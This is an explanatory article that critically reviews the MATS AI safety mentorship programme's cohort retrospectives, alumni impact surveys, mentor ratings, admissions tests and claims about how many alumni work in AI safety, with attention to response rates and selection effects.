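# The MATS Alumni Impact Analyses and Cohort Retrospectives

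## What MATS is and what its reports measure

MATS is a mentorship programme that brings new researchers into AI safety, the field concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs them with established researchers for two to three months of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley, California, and supports many of them for some months afterwards. The initials long stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and the programme was previously called SERI MATS. MATS calls its participants "scholars" in its evaluation reports and "fellows" in recent material. It has run since late 2021, with mentors from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

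Since 2023, MATS staff have published four long reports on how scholars and mentors rated the programme and where scholars went afterwards. The programme's design and goals strongly affect what these reports can show.

### Scholars, mentors and phases

MATS looks for people with technical research experience at roughly postgraduate level, though some mentors accept engineering experience instead. In the Summer 2023 cohort, 37% of scholars had a bachelor's degree or less, 40% had a master's or were working towards one, and 23% had a PhD or were working towards one. About a third were students. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, anyone aged 18 or over may apply, with or without a background in AI safety.

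Mentors choose their scholars, help set the research question and then meet them at least weekly. The selection tasks can be demanding. Neel Nanda, who mentors work on interpretability (finding out how a neural network does what it does), asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show how far they got. In Summer 2023, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%, and the mentor who accepted no one found no application good enough. MATS has since centralised the early rounds. According to an unsigned MATS analysis of its own admissions (MATS, 2026), language models screened and scored the Summer 2026 applications before mentors ranked the remaining ones. MATS now makes offers through a matching process that uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings.

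Mentoring varies a lot between MATS scholars, so average results for the program combine quite different experiences. About a quarter of the Summer 2023 scholars said they had total creative control over their research direction, another quarter picked a project from a list or were given one, and the rest fell somewhere between. Roughly half said their mentor discussed the work only at a high level. In the following winter cohort, the median scholar had two hours of a mentor's attention a week.

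Scholars also get help from MATS's own staff. In Summer 2023, staff offered Scholar Support, optional one-to-one coaching on planning, productivity and careers. The coaches didn't share what they heard with mentors, so that scholars could admit to problems without worrying about their evaluation. MATS staff began to suspect that strict confidentiality was limiting how much they could help. That autumn, in a trial with the mentor Ethan Perez, a staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of his scholars and sent him a written report on their progress and obstacles. This approach, called research management, became the main form of support from the winter cohort on.

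The core of the programme is the research phase. According to MATS, in Summer 2023 it lasted eight weeks and followed a four-week remote training phase. By Winter 2023-24 the research phase had grown to ten weeks, and only Nanda's scholars still had a separate training phase; the others joined weekly discussions of AI safety strategy instead. Halfway through the research phase, each scholar writes a research plan that describes a risk from AI, a way to reduce it, and a project that would contribute to this. At the end, scholars present their results to the cohort and to outside researchers.

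Scholars can then apply for an extension phase, which exists because ten weeks is rarely enough to finish a paper. Staff label each extension by its cohort, so 5.1 follows cohort 5.0. MATS reported that nearly all the scholars in the 5.1 extension had stayed on because their research was only starting to gain momentum. At that time, MATS based admission on the mentor's endorsement, the grade of the research plan and whether the scholar had raised outside money, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or the foundation Open Philanthropy. It accepted 25 of 33 applicants for the extension after Summer 2023 and 36 of 50 for the one after Winter 2023-24.

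An extension now lasts six to twelve months, and MATS pays for it. In its call for Autumn 2026, MATS wrote that over 80% of fellows receive an extension. In the next call, for Winter 2027, it wrote that more than 80% of candidates *who apply* secure one. The second figure is a share of applicants only, so it could be true of a cohort in which half the scholars never applied.

### Growth

Applications have risen much faster than places. The application counts from Summer 2024 onwards come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the same unsigned analysis. It covers only completed applications, so the two earlier figures may not be strictly comparable. The only scholar number for Winter 2024-25 is the 80 that MATS expected to take when it was choosing mentors. The Summer 2025 figures are from MATS's *Summer 2025* page, and MATS announced the Summer 2026 figures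 in advance.

| Cohort | Applicants | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 (4.0) | 461 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023-24 (5.0) | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024-25 (7.0) | 878 | about 80 expected | – |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2025-26 (9.0) | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | 120 planned | 100 planned |

The retrospective on the Winter 2023-24 cohort is inconsistent about the number of mentors. MATS staff give the number as 20 in the opening but later name 23, seven returning and sixteen new.

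MATS accepted about 15% of applicants in each of the first two cohorts in the table, under 7% in Summer 2025, and a little over 5% in Summer 2026. Recent scholars therefore faced much more selective admissions than the scholars whose careers MATS has followed longest, and findings about the early cohorts may not apply to recent ones.

MATS reported a total of 446 scholars over four years in its call for Summer 2026, and 631 alumni in its call for Winter 2027, which had a September 2026 deadline. Part of the rise comes from MATS moving from two cohorts a year to three by adding an autumn cohort. MATS plans to run the first autumn cohort, its latest, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. Its *Autumn 2026* page lists the dates and mentors but not the number of scholars. The latest cohort with a stated size is Summer 2026, which is also the largest so far, with 120 planned scholars.

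### What the programme is meant to achieve

MATS staff describe their theory of change, or how they expect the programme to achieve its goals, as widening a talent pipeline. They want scholars to go on to work at existing AI safety organisations, start new ones or do research independently. Mentors also gain research assistance and practice at supervising.

On this account, mentor time is the scarce input, because mentoring takes good AI safety researchers away from their research. In Winter 2023-24, 95% of mentors said that time for one more scholar would have come out of their own projects. This is why MATS would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

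MATS is short of funded places and of time from the mentors whose research it thinks most likely to reduce catastrophic risk, but not of people willing to mentor. Money limited the size of both 2023 cohorts, and staff divided scholars among mentors who would often have taken more. For Winter 2024-25, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for 223 scholars in total, nearly three times the places MATS expected to have. For Summer 2025, 115 people offered, and about half took part. Surveying scholars cannot show whether MATS has judged the mentors' research correctly.

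MATS staff also expect impact to be long-tailed, with a few scholars in each cohort accounting for most of it. In an exchange with readers of the first retrospective, they agreed that the number might be between one and five. If so, averages are a poor guide to impact. Suppose three scholars out of sixty have more impact than the rest combined, but they had a bad time and rated the programme 5 out of 10 instead of 10. The average rating would drop by only a quarter of a point, which would be easy to miss.

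MATS aims to improve scholars' depth, breadth and taste. *Depth* is a thorough grasp of one specialist area, with the technical skill to do new work in it. *Breadth* is familiarity with the wider field, including its organisations and research agendas, and knowledge of useful results from neighbouring subjects. *Taste* is judgement about which questions to ask, which assumptions to test, and when to drop a line of work. Staff measured all three by asking scholars to rate themselves and by asking mentors. Taste is probably the hardest to observe in ten weeks, since it may take a year or more to recognise that a choice of problem was good.

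Later careers are a better test of MATS than satisfaction scores, because MATS aims to produce working researchers, and a scholar can enjoy a summer in Berkeley and then return to an unrelated job. Research done during the programme is a closer measure than satisfaction, but MATS staff rank it below later careers, and some mentors tell scholars to care less about output and to change projects often to develop research taste. One reader of the first retrospective objected that good original work in the programme is a strong sign of promise and can be judged much sooner than a career. That seems right, although the reader conceded that a scholar may produce a fine paper because the mentor handed over a ready-made project. MATS staff thought they would have to wait three to twelve months after the programme to assess a scholar's trajectory, and they left careers for a separate report.

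### The four reports

The first report, the retrospective on Summer 2023, appeared in December 2023. Rocket Drew and Juan Gil did most of the work, with Christian Smith, McKenna Fitzgerald, Laura Vaughan and Ryan Kidd. They surveyed scholars at the start and end of the research phase and asked mentors how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing, so the answers cover scholars still in the programme or just leaving it.

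MATS posted the retrospective on Winter 2023-24 to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on 11 May 2024. Drew was again the main contributor, and Kidd managed and edited the project. The design was much the same as before, but mentors answered more questions about their own experience. Scholars took surveys at the beginning and end, and 56 of the 63 completed the final one. Mentors assessed their scholars' skills halfway through, with about five weeks left.

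MATS next examined careers in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024; the first author signs with a username), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 September 2024. The report covers the first four cohorts, from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. MATS surveyed these alumni in early to mid 2024 and received 72 responses. Some had left the programme about two years earlier. Others had finished their research phase only the previous September, or around New Year if they took the extension. The report pools them, so its figures for "alumni" combine people who had very different amounts of time to find a job or publish a paper.

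The last of the four reports, on the Spring 2024 extension (5.1), follows 36 scholars from the winter cohort. MATS surveyed them as the extension ended in July 2024 and got 16 replies. About five months later, staff surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36. The employment figures date from December 2024, so the report must date from then or later. Of the four, it comes closest to tracking the same people over time, but its samples are very small.

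MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents from cohorts 1.0 to 8.1. The results appear in the unsigned admissions analysis from May 2026, where MATS warns that the sample is "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

### Response rates, selection effects and counterfactuals

That warning concerns the *response rate*, the share of people sent a survey who answered it. For the 2024 alumni survey it was 46%, or 72 of about 157 people. When the rate is low, the many people who didn't answer may differ from those who did. Suppose 100 alumni receive a survey, 46 reply, and 23 of those have research jobs. Half the respondents have research jobs, but the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 23% to 77%. Someone who left the field has less reason to fill in a form from MATS, so the results probably make alumni outcomes look better than they are.

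Even if everybody replied, the results would still include a *selection effect*, a difference in outcomes that comes from who was admitted rather than from what the programme did. A programme that selected strong applicants could have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. In Winter 2023-24, MATS gave some applicants a standard programming test, and 40% of accepted scholars had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. If those scholars later get more engineering jobs than rejected applicants, part of the gap will have existed before the programme began.

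The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people and jobs had MATS not existed. When asked what they would have done without MATS, one scholar that winter named the Astra Fellowship, a programme running at the same time in another Berkeley office, and after that a PhD. If this person now works in AI safety, MATS can take credit only for the difference it made over Astra. Similarly, when a safety team hires a MATS alumnus for a post that another able candidate would have filled, the field gains the difference between the two, plus whatever the other candidate does instead.

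## Surveys and mentor ratings taken during the programme

Scholars in both 2023 cohorts said they would readily recommend MATS to a friend or colleague. In Summer 2023, the average answer was 8.9 out of 10 and nobody answered below 6 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). The following winter, the average was 9.2. MATS also reports a Net Promoter Score (NPS), the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below.

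| Measure | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend MATS, mean (NPS) | 8.9 (69) | 9.2 (74) |
| Rating of own mentor, mean | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Would recommend staff coaching, mean (NPS) | 7.9 (28) | 7.9 (23) |
| Value of coaching, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 |
| Value of coaching, median | $750 | $1,000 |
| Change in self-rated breadth of knowledge, mean | +1.75 | +1.93 |
| New professional contacts, median | 4.5 | 5 |
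| Publication record still an obstacle at the end | 75% | over 60% |
| Mentor's support for the research continuing, mean | 8.1 | 8.1 |

"Coaching" here means the optional Scholar Support in summer and research management in winter. The rise in NPS from 69 to 74 is too small to show that the programme got better. Three of the 56 winter respondents giving a 9 instead of an 8 would be enough to produce it.

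In Summer 2023, scholars gave Alignment 201, an AI safety course taught through discussion groups in the training phase, an average rating of 6.8 out of 10, for an NPS of -18. Their willingness to give low marks makes their praise for the rest of the programme easier to believe. The two statistics can also give very different impressions, since the average alone suggests a modest success.

Scholars disagreed about where the value of MATS came from. In summer, 61% said at least half of it came from their mentor, and some who credited their mentor with very little still reviewed that mentor warmly. In winter, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others chose their fellow scholars. Mentors were a little less enthusiastic about MATS than scholars. In winter, their average likelihood of recommending it was 8.2, with an NPS of 37.

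### Averages and typical scholars

The dollar values scholars put on coaching are the clearest example of a misleading average. MATS asked scholars how large a grant they would have needed in place of the coaching to be equally happy. In summer the mean was $3,705, but half the respondents said $750 or less. One scholar said $40,000 and confirmed when staff checked that it wasn't a typo.

That answer explains only part of the gap. Scholars also estimated how many productive hours they had gained from coaching. Their estimates totalled 658 hours and averaged 22, which implies about 30 respondents. If the same number answered the money question, leaving out the $40,000 answer would reduce the mean to roughly $2,450, still three times the median. A few scholars seem to have gained a lot from coaching, while most gained a little. Attendance fits this pattern, as ten scholars accounted for half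 of all coaching hours.

Whether the switch to research management looks like a good idea also depends on the statistic used. The mean valuation more than halved between the cohorts, while the median rose by a third. The median is the better guide to what a typical scholar thought, but neither figure reliably measures what the support was worth in dollars. Among winter scholars who said research management had gained them productive hours, the valuations worked out at $160 per hour gained, over five times their hourly stipend. Some of them may have been counting other benefits, such as emotional support, and it's easy to name a large sum when the question is hypothetical.

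### Skills, contacts and obstacles

MATS measured skills better in winter than in summer. In Summer 2023, staff asked about breadth at the start and end of the programme, but about technical skill only at the end. Scholars then rated how much more their technical skill had improved than they would have expected from a summer without MATS. The average was 7.2 on a scale from "no improvement" to "significant improvement", which gave scholars no way to report that they would have learned more elsewhere. In winter, staff asked the same questions at the start and end, and described what points on each scale meant. For technical depth, 5 meant average for a researcher in the area and 10 meant world class. Scholars' ratings rose by 1.53 points for depth, 1.93 for breadth, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for their grasp of how their work might reduce AI risk.

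A few scholars rated themselves lower at the end of the programme. Rocket and colleagues suggested that these scholars had answered inconsistently or had discovered how much they didn't know. A reader who had been through MATS suggested that they really did know less, since MATS had made this reader concentrate on a few areas and read less widely. Staff agreed that forgetting was plausible. Self-ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. People will understate their progress if they become aware of their ignorance, but they may also overstate it after spending ten weeks on a programme.

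Mentors' ratings are a partial check on this. Halfway through the winter programme, mentors scored the same four skills and tended to rate scholars higher than the scholars rated themselves, so scholars probably weren't exaggerating their ability. But because mentors scored each scholar only once, their ratings can't confirm the improvement.

To count contacts, MATS asked scholars at the start and end of the programme how many people in the field they would feel comfortable approaching for advice, such as a 30-minute conversation about careers. The median increase was about five in both cohorts. These numbers are rough, since one summer scholar's answer fell from 30 to 20, and staff excluded another scholar who went from 0 to 999 and explained that they now felt able to message anyone. In winter, remote scholars reported smaller gains, which is consistent with the gains coming from meeting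 people in Berkeley.

Scholars reported fewer obstacles to a career in AI safety at the end of each programme than at the start, with some exceptions. Publication record was the most common remaining obstacle in both cohorts. The share of scholars naming it rose during the summer programme and fell during the winter one, which staff attributed to winter scholars choosing more publishable projects. Funding became less of a worry during the summer programme and more of one during the winter programme.

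The result on grant applications is stronger because it reflects the decisions of a funder with its own standards, as well as how scholars felt. At the start of the winter programme, 69% of scholars were unconfident about writing a proposal, and by the end 82% were confident. Of the 42 who then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for the extension phase, 30 received funding. These figures are not compared with those for similar applicants from outside MATS.

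### How surveys changed the programme

The largest decision that MATS based on a survey was to cut the stipend. Summer 2023 scholars received $40 an hour. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have taken part, and the average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week. Of those alumni, 35% would have taken part without a stipend, and the average among the rest was $21.79 an hour.

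MATS and AI Safety Support, the organisation that paid the stipends, settled on $30 an hour for the winter, or $4,800 a month, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni surveyed. According to MATS, this allowed the programme to take about 18 more scholars. That estimate looks slightly high, because the money that paid 63 scholars at $30 would have paid about 47 at $40, a difference of 16, and each extra scholar also needs housing and a desk.

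Staff recognised two weaknesses in the survey. Alumni already knew how useful MATS had been to them, whereas applicants have to guess. The survey also had survivorship bias, because it missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. Staff had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. One alumnus who would have come unpaid still thought the stipend mattered, as a sign that MATS was serious and wanted serious people.

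Staff argued that these problems would arise at any stipend, and that even the best possible one would put off some applicants. That is true, but it doesn't show how many stayed away or how good they were. The new rate has stayed roughly the same, with MATS offering $5,000 a month for Autumn 2026.

Feedback led to smaller changes too. Over half of the winter scholars wanted fewer of the weekly strategy discussions that had replaced Alignment 201, so staff decided to make them opt-in. They also cut guest speaker seminars from 23 to 12 because attendance had been low. When 40% of the mentors who had worked with a research manager said the manager could use more research experience, MATS made this a key factor in hiring. Satisfaction surveys are well suited to decisions like these because respondents know whether a seminar was worth their time.

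### What mentors thought of their scholars

Mentors rated how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing. The Summer 2023 retrospective highlighted that 94% of scholars got 7 out of 10 or higher. On LessWrong, one reader objected that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result was closer to "6% of scholars failed" than to "94% of scholars succeeded". Another felt the summary oversold the programme.

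Staff replied that mentors had given 18% of scholars a 10 and 28% a 9, or 46% in all. That leaves 48% with a 7 or 8, and 6% with a 6 or below. These figures give an NPS of 40 (46 minus 6), but MATS reported 38. Rounding is unlikely to explain the two-point gap, which is about one scholar in a cohort of 60. In the same exchange, staff corrected a chart that had cut off the ratings of 10, so another small error may explain the gap.

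An 8 is lukewarm from some mentors but not from others. One mentor wrote that they gave 7s and 8s to scholars they were excited about and saved 9s and 10s for the most obvious cases, which partly persuaded one of the critics. But MATS had told mentors that 10 meant they would be very disappointed if the research stopped and 5 meant they were on the fence, so a 7 on that scale is mild support. The 94% figure is accurate, but it combines mild and strong support, so the 46% figure is more informative.

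The winter average was also 8.1, but MATS had changed the scale. A 5 now meant that the mentor "moderately" preferred the scholar to continue, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Mentors in both cohorts had reasons to score generously, since they had picked the scholars themselves and their endorsement helped decide whether a good collaborator could stay for an extension.

Mentors also differ in their standards. In winter, mentors at the leading AI companies gave their scholars an average rating of 7.3 for motivation to make AI go well, while other mentors gave theirs 8.0. MATS staff thought the company mentors probably judged more strictly and also had somewhat less motivated scholars. A critic thought the second explanation much more likely. The ratings can't separate the two explanations, because the two groups of mentors rated different scholars.

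### Mentors' forecasts

In winter, MATS also asked mentors which achievements each scholar could likely manage in the next year "if they wanted to". Of the 56 scholars they assessed, mentors thought 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI lab, and 9 (16%) could found a new AI safety research organisation.

These forecasts of ability were made halfway through a ten-week programme. They are hard to prove wrong, because a scholar who never founds an organisation may not have wanted to. The forecast about lab jobs is easier to test, because many scholars wanted those jobs.

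The closest check on these forecasts is a follow-up, about ten months later, of the extension that came after this cohort. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a frontier lab and did so, although several had tried. One scholar did join a lab, in a technical role outside safety. One co-founded the organisation Decode Research. About 57% had published a peer-reviewed paper, but elsewhere in the same report the 57% applies only to the three-quarters who had published anything, which would make it 43% of the whole group.

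Only 18 people took part in that follow-up, and hiring also depends on how many posts are open, so a mentor could have judged a scholar's skill correctly but misjudged the job market. Still, the forecast for lab jobs looks too optimistic, especially since MATS had selected these scholars for further support and one would expect them to do better than the rest of the cohort.

The unsigned admissions analysis from May 2026 contains a second check. Its label, "Generated 2026-05-10", and a note about saving a data problem to "project memory" suggest that a language model wrote much of the analysis. It very likely came from inside MATS, because it uses records of individual applicants and their mentors' evaluations, but MATS doesn't seem to have announced it or vouched for its results.

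MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) gives publication figures for 51 scholars from the winter cohort. About 33 of them, or 65%, had at least one publication of any kind some two years later. This is below the mentors' forecast of 77%, even though the forecast was for a first-author paper at a top conference and covered a shorter period. The data may miss some papers, and some scholars probably didn't try to publish. Both checks suggest that the mentors were too optimistic, but neither is strong evidence.

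### Mentor ratings and admissions tests

The same analysis has two findings about what mentor ratings measure, but its written summaries sometimes contradict the tables beside them. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), for example, the share of variation in mentor ratings that application data can explain is under 25% in the text, but 8%, 34% and 26% for three cohorts in the table.

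Mentors' separate ratings of scholars mostly reflect a single overall impression. Mentors in recent cohorts have scored scholars on skill in their research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. That combination would capture about 25% of the variation if the four scores were unrelated and varied equally, and 100% if they always moved together. In the four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2025-26, it captured between 60% and 69%, with nearly equal weights, so it was close to a plain average.

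The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect raises their marks in others. That may be right, but the calculation would give the same result if able researchers really were good at several things at once. The next-best combination captured a further 21% to 23%, so the four scores aren't interchangeable. If the earlier cohorts' ratings followed the same pattern, their averages for depth, breadth and taste are less independent than they look.

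Mentors' ratings also agree only weakly with other people's judgements of the same scholars. In MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses*, the correlation between mentors' ratings and the grades scholars received for their research plans fell from 0.23 to 0.11 to 0.06 over three cohorts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. According to the Summer 2023 retrospective, some mentors had told their scholars to neglect the plan and get on with their research, which could explain the low correlations even if the ratings were sound.

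MATS gives many applicants a standard programming test. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), applicants who passed the mentors' bar outscored those who didn't in 70% to 78% of random pairings, where chance would give 50%. This fits the winter 2023-24 figures, in which perfect scores were much more common among accepted scholars than among applicants. But among scholars in the programme, test scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings, with correlations of -0.11, -0.18 and +0.02 in three cohorts. The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

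Correlations shrink among people who have already been selected, so a weak correlation between test scores and research performance among scholars doesn't show that the test is uninformative. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among all applicants. If MATS admits mainly high scorers, so that the spread of scores is half as wide among scholars as among applicants, the correlation among scholars falls to about 0.28. It falls because scholars differ less in what the test measures, so other influences on their performance matter more by comparison.

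Selection can also push the correlation below zero. A mentor who admits a weak programmer usually does so because of another strength, such as an excellent research record. Among those admitted, low test scores therefore tend to go with other strengths, and the weak programmers may do as well as the strong ones or better. The samples are also small, at about 70 scholars, so the margin of error on each correlation is roughly 0.24 either way.

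So the test may be useless for predicting research performance, or it may be keeping out people who would have struggled. To find out, MATS would have to admit some applicants without looking at their scores. One mentor's experience in the winter cohort is weak evidence against ignoring programming skill. The mentor turned down one applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, then told MATS in a later survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

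## What alumni did afterwards: jobs, publications and new organisations

When MATS surveyed its first four cohorts in 2024, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on AI alignment or control. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and control means preventing harm from systems that don't. The 78% combines the 49% who chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and the 29% who chose "conducting alignment research independently". One respondent (1.4%) counted as working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

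These categories are broad. The 49% includes interns, and the 29% doesn't separate people with a secure grant from people without one. One alumnus had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another was a postdoctoral researcher in a different subject who thought about alignment in their spare time.

The 78% comes to 56 of roughly 72 respondents. About 157 alumni received the survey, so roughly 85 didn't answer. The true share was 36% (56 of 157) if none of those 85 worked on alignment, and 90% (141 of 157) if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but if the people who didn't answer were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the true share was about 57%.

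Of the respondents, 54% (39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer, so at most about 25 people (35% of respondents) reported accepting a job. However, 35 people said they were working or interning on alignment or control. The others may have started organisations, counted a PhD as work or found a place without a formal interview. When MATS asked what support would help, 39% of respondents wanted job recommendations and 46% wanted more research collaborators, although 63% had already met a collaborator through MATS.

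### The corrected capabilities figure

MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, based on five people. Two of them hadn't completed the programme before Winter 2023-24, so the survey shouldn't have covered them. Two others first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Removing these four left one person out of 72, or 1.4%. Including the two late answers would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would be misleading because it would leave out several other alumni who had also answered late.

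That is a fair reason for using 1.4%, but the people who didn't answer could easily change the result. If one in ten of them had moved into capabilities work, the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

The label is also a rough guide to what people were doing. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires most of its general abilities, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Alumni on the safety teams of AI companies generally chose the alignment category, and some chose both categories, so the survey can't show how many alumni worked at those companies. When a reader asked for that number, MATS replied that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, and would share the results.

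### Five months after the Spring 2024 extension

The follow-up of the Spring 2024 extension covers the job search in more detail, and its results are less encouraging. Of the 18 scholars who replied to MATS, eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were doing PhDs, but only one was at a technical safety organisation.

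The group doing "some" safety work probably includes people who did very little. The scholar who joined a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) didn't work on safety there. Another was building skills in industry outside the field. The percentages add up to 100 only if both count as doing some safety work. Because half the scholars didn't take part, the share of all 36 working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

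MATS defined employment broadly, as any paid position in a company, academia or another programme. It called the three cases of unemployment a partial failure on its part to prepare scholars for life after the programme. Staff blamed a shortage of jobs, a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to jobs in industry and, for some scholars, too little skill or experience. They planned to offer more career coaching and to look for scholars at risk earlier.

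Scholars had expected some of these problems. As the extension ended, 16 of them answered questions about their plans. About 43% said they most wanted to join an existing organisation, and at least 60% worried about meeting the requirements for technical jobs, such as the three to five years of engineering experience expected at top labs. Many non-US scholars mentioned visas. By the follow-up, none of those who hoped to join a frontier lab had clearly succeeded, and at least one of them was unemployed. Two people had started or continued the PhDs they had planned, one had got the job they wanted at a safety organisation, and one had co-founded a new organisation.

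A survey five months after the programme can miss jobs that alumni take later. Johannes Treutlein, for example, took part in Summer 2022, started a PhD after MATS and joined Anthropic in 2024, according to MATS's home page. MATS chose to feature his story, so it doesn't show how common such careers are, but similar delays may help explain why more people had jobs in the 2024 survey, which included alumni from two years earlier.

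The number of openings also affects whether alumni find jobs. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS's then co-executive director Ryan Kidd estimated that the AI safety field was growing by about 25% a year and said that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. He also said that employers had money to hire but struggled to find people who met their standards, especially people who could soon manage others. If so, a scholar can do good research at MATS and still fail to get a job, even while organisations say they are short of staff.

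### The claim that 80% work in AI safety

In its call for Summer 2026 applications, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, right after giving a total of 446 scholars. Its home page also gives the 80% figure for alumni in general, just after a total of 527 researchers. But in its calls for Winter 2025-26 and Autumn 2026, and in its mailing about Summer 2026, MATS applies the figure only to alumni who graduated before 2025.

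Subtracting the roughly 80 scholars expected in Winter 2024-25 and the 98 in Summer 2025 from 446 leaves about 270 earlier alumni. Eighty per cent of that group is about 215 people, compared with about 355 for all 446. The smaller number fits better with the Winter 2025-26 call, in which MATS counts "200+" of the earlier alumni at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

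Leaving out recent scholars is sensible, since 75 of the 98 from Summer 2025 went straight into an extension. They were doing AI safety research, but still with MATS support, so their work is weak evidence of what scholars do once that support ends.

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that 80% of the larger group of 446 had "permanent jobs in AI safety", though he added that some were independent researchers living on grants, which most people would not consider a permanent job. He also thought that 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity. That would be a much higher rate than in the extension follow-up, in which three of 18 people had no job, though some may have found work since.

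MATS doesn't explain in any of these announcements how it arrived at 80%. The figure most likely comes from the research into each alumnus's employer that MATS described in 2024. If so, it could be much better than a survey result, because staff can use public profiles to find out where people work even if they never reply to MATS. But MATS would still have to define AI safety work and decide how to count people whom staff couldn't trace, and it hasn't said how it did either.

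The 80% figure probably also comes from a single count. It stayed the same between the calls for Winter 2025-26 and Autumn 2026, while MATS raised its total of published papers from over 115 to over 200. Kidd wrote in 2026 that an updated impact analysis was under way, but MATS doesn't seem to have published it yet.

The alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 can't fill the gap. MATS's unsigned admissions analysis gives separate percentages for working at an AI safety organisation and at a frontier lab. For the Summer 2025 extension, these are 94% and 100%, so some people must be counted in both. The text puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+", but no cohort in the table is below 83%. Also, 33 of the 106 people in the table came from the Summer 2025 cohort or its extension and had hardly had time to leave MATS and find a job.

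### An outside count of fellowship alumni

The best-known outside attempt to trace alumni, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, also reports a figure of about 80%. Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine AI safety and governance programmes, including 218 from MATS, during a summer project, apparently in 2025. He had posted the results by mid-February 2026.

Clay's 80% figure covers all nine programmes together, and about two-thirds of the profiles come from programmes other than MATS. He extracted information with AI tools, then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. When a surprised reader asked how he had defined this, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He described the result as a rough indication and cited MATS's similar figure to support it, so the two figures are less independent than they look.

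Clay's sample contains only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimated that these were between a third and a half of all alumni. His 218 MATS profiles are about half of the 446 scholars MATS had counted. Someone who has left AI safety has less reason to mention a short fellowship in it, so the sample probably overstates how many people stayed. Senior researchers may also drop an early fellowship from their profiles, which may create a smaller bias the other way. The data also includes some people who were still in a programme.

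Because of the missing profiles, the estimate could be far off. If Clay's sample covers half of all alumni and 80% of that half work in AI safety, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. That range is about as wide as the 2024 survey's, even though Clay didn't need anyone to answer a questionnaire.

His data is more informative about how people move between programmes, since this depends less on how one defines AI safety work. Only 15 of the 218 MATS scholars (6.9%) did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 11.1% of people across the nine programmes. About 15% of MATS scholars had done one before MATS. MATS therefore seems to come later in people's careers than some other programmes. But people may leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, so the real numbers could be higher.

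Clay also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5% of the whole sample, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He didn't say how many of them came from MATS or what their jobs were.

### Publications

In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents (49 people) had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong (45%), though MATS doesn't make clear whether this is a share of respondents or of publications.

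The 68% figure comes from a yes-or-no question about publishing, so a short LessWrong post counts the same as a scientific paper, even though it doesn't have to pass peer review. The share of alumni who had published a scientific paper is therefore a different figure. Some LessWrong posts are substantial research, though. Marius Hobbhahn published several pieces on interpretability there before he became head of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London. By contrast, Nina Panickssery's work in the Summer 2023 cohort led to a conference paper on steering a language model by changing its internal activity, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology.

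The extension follow-up has a similar problem. About 75% of scholars had published something, but that could be a blog post or code. The 57% figure for peer-reviewed papers could be a share of all 18 people or only of those who had published something. The second reading fits the arithmetic better, because no whole number of people out of 18 rounds to 57%, whereas eight out of 14 does, and 14 out of 18 is close to three-quarters. If MATS calculated it that way, eight of the 18 people, or 44%, had a peer-reviewed paper.

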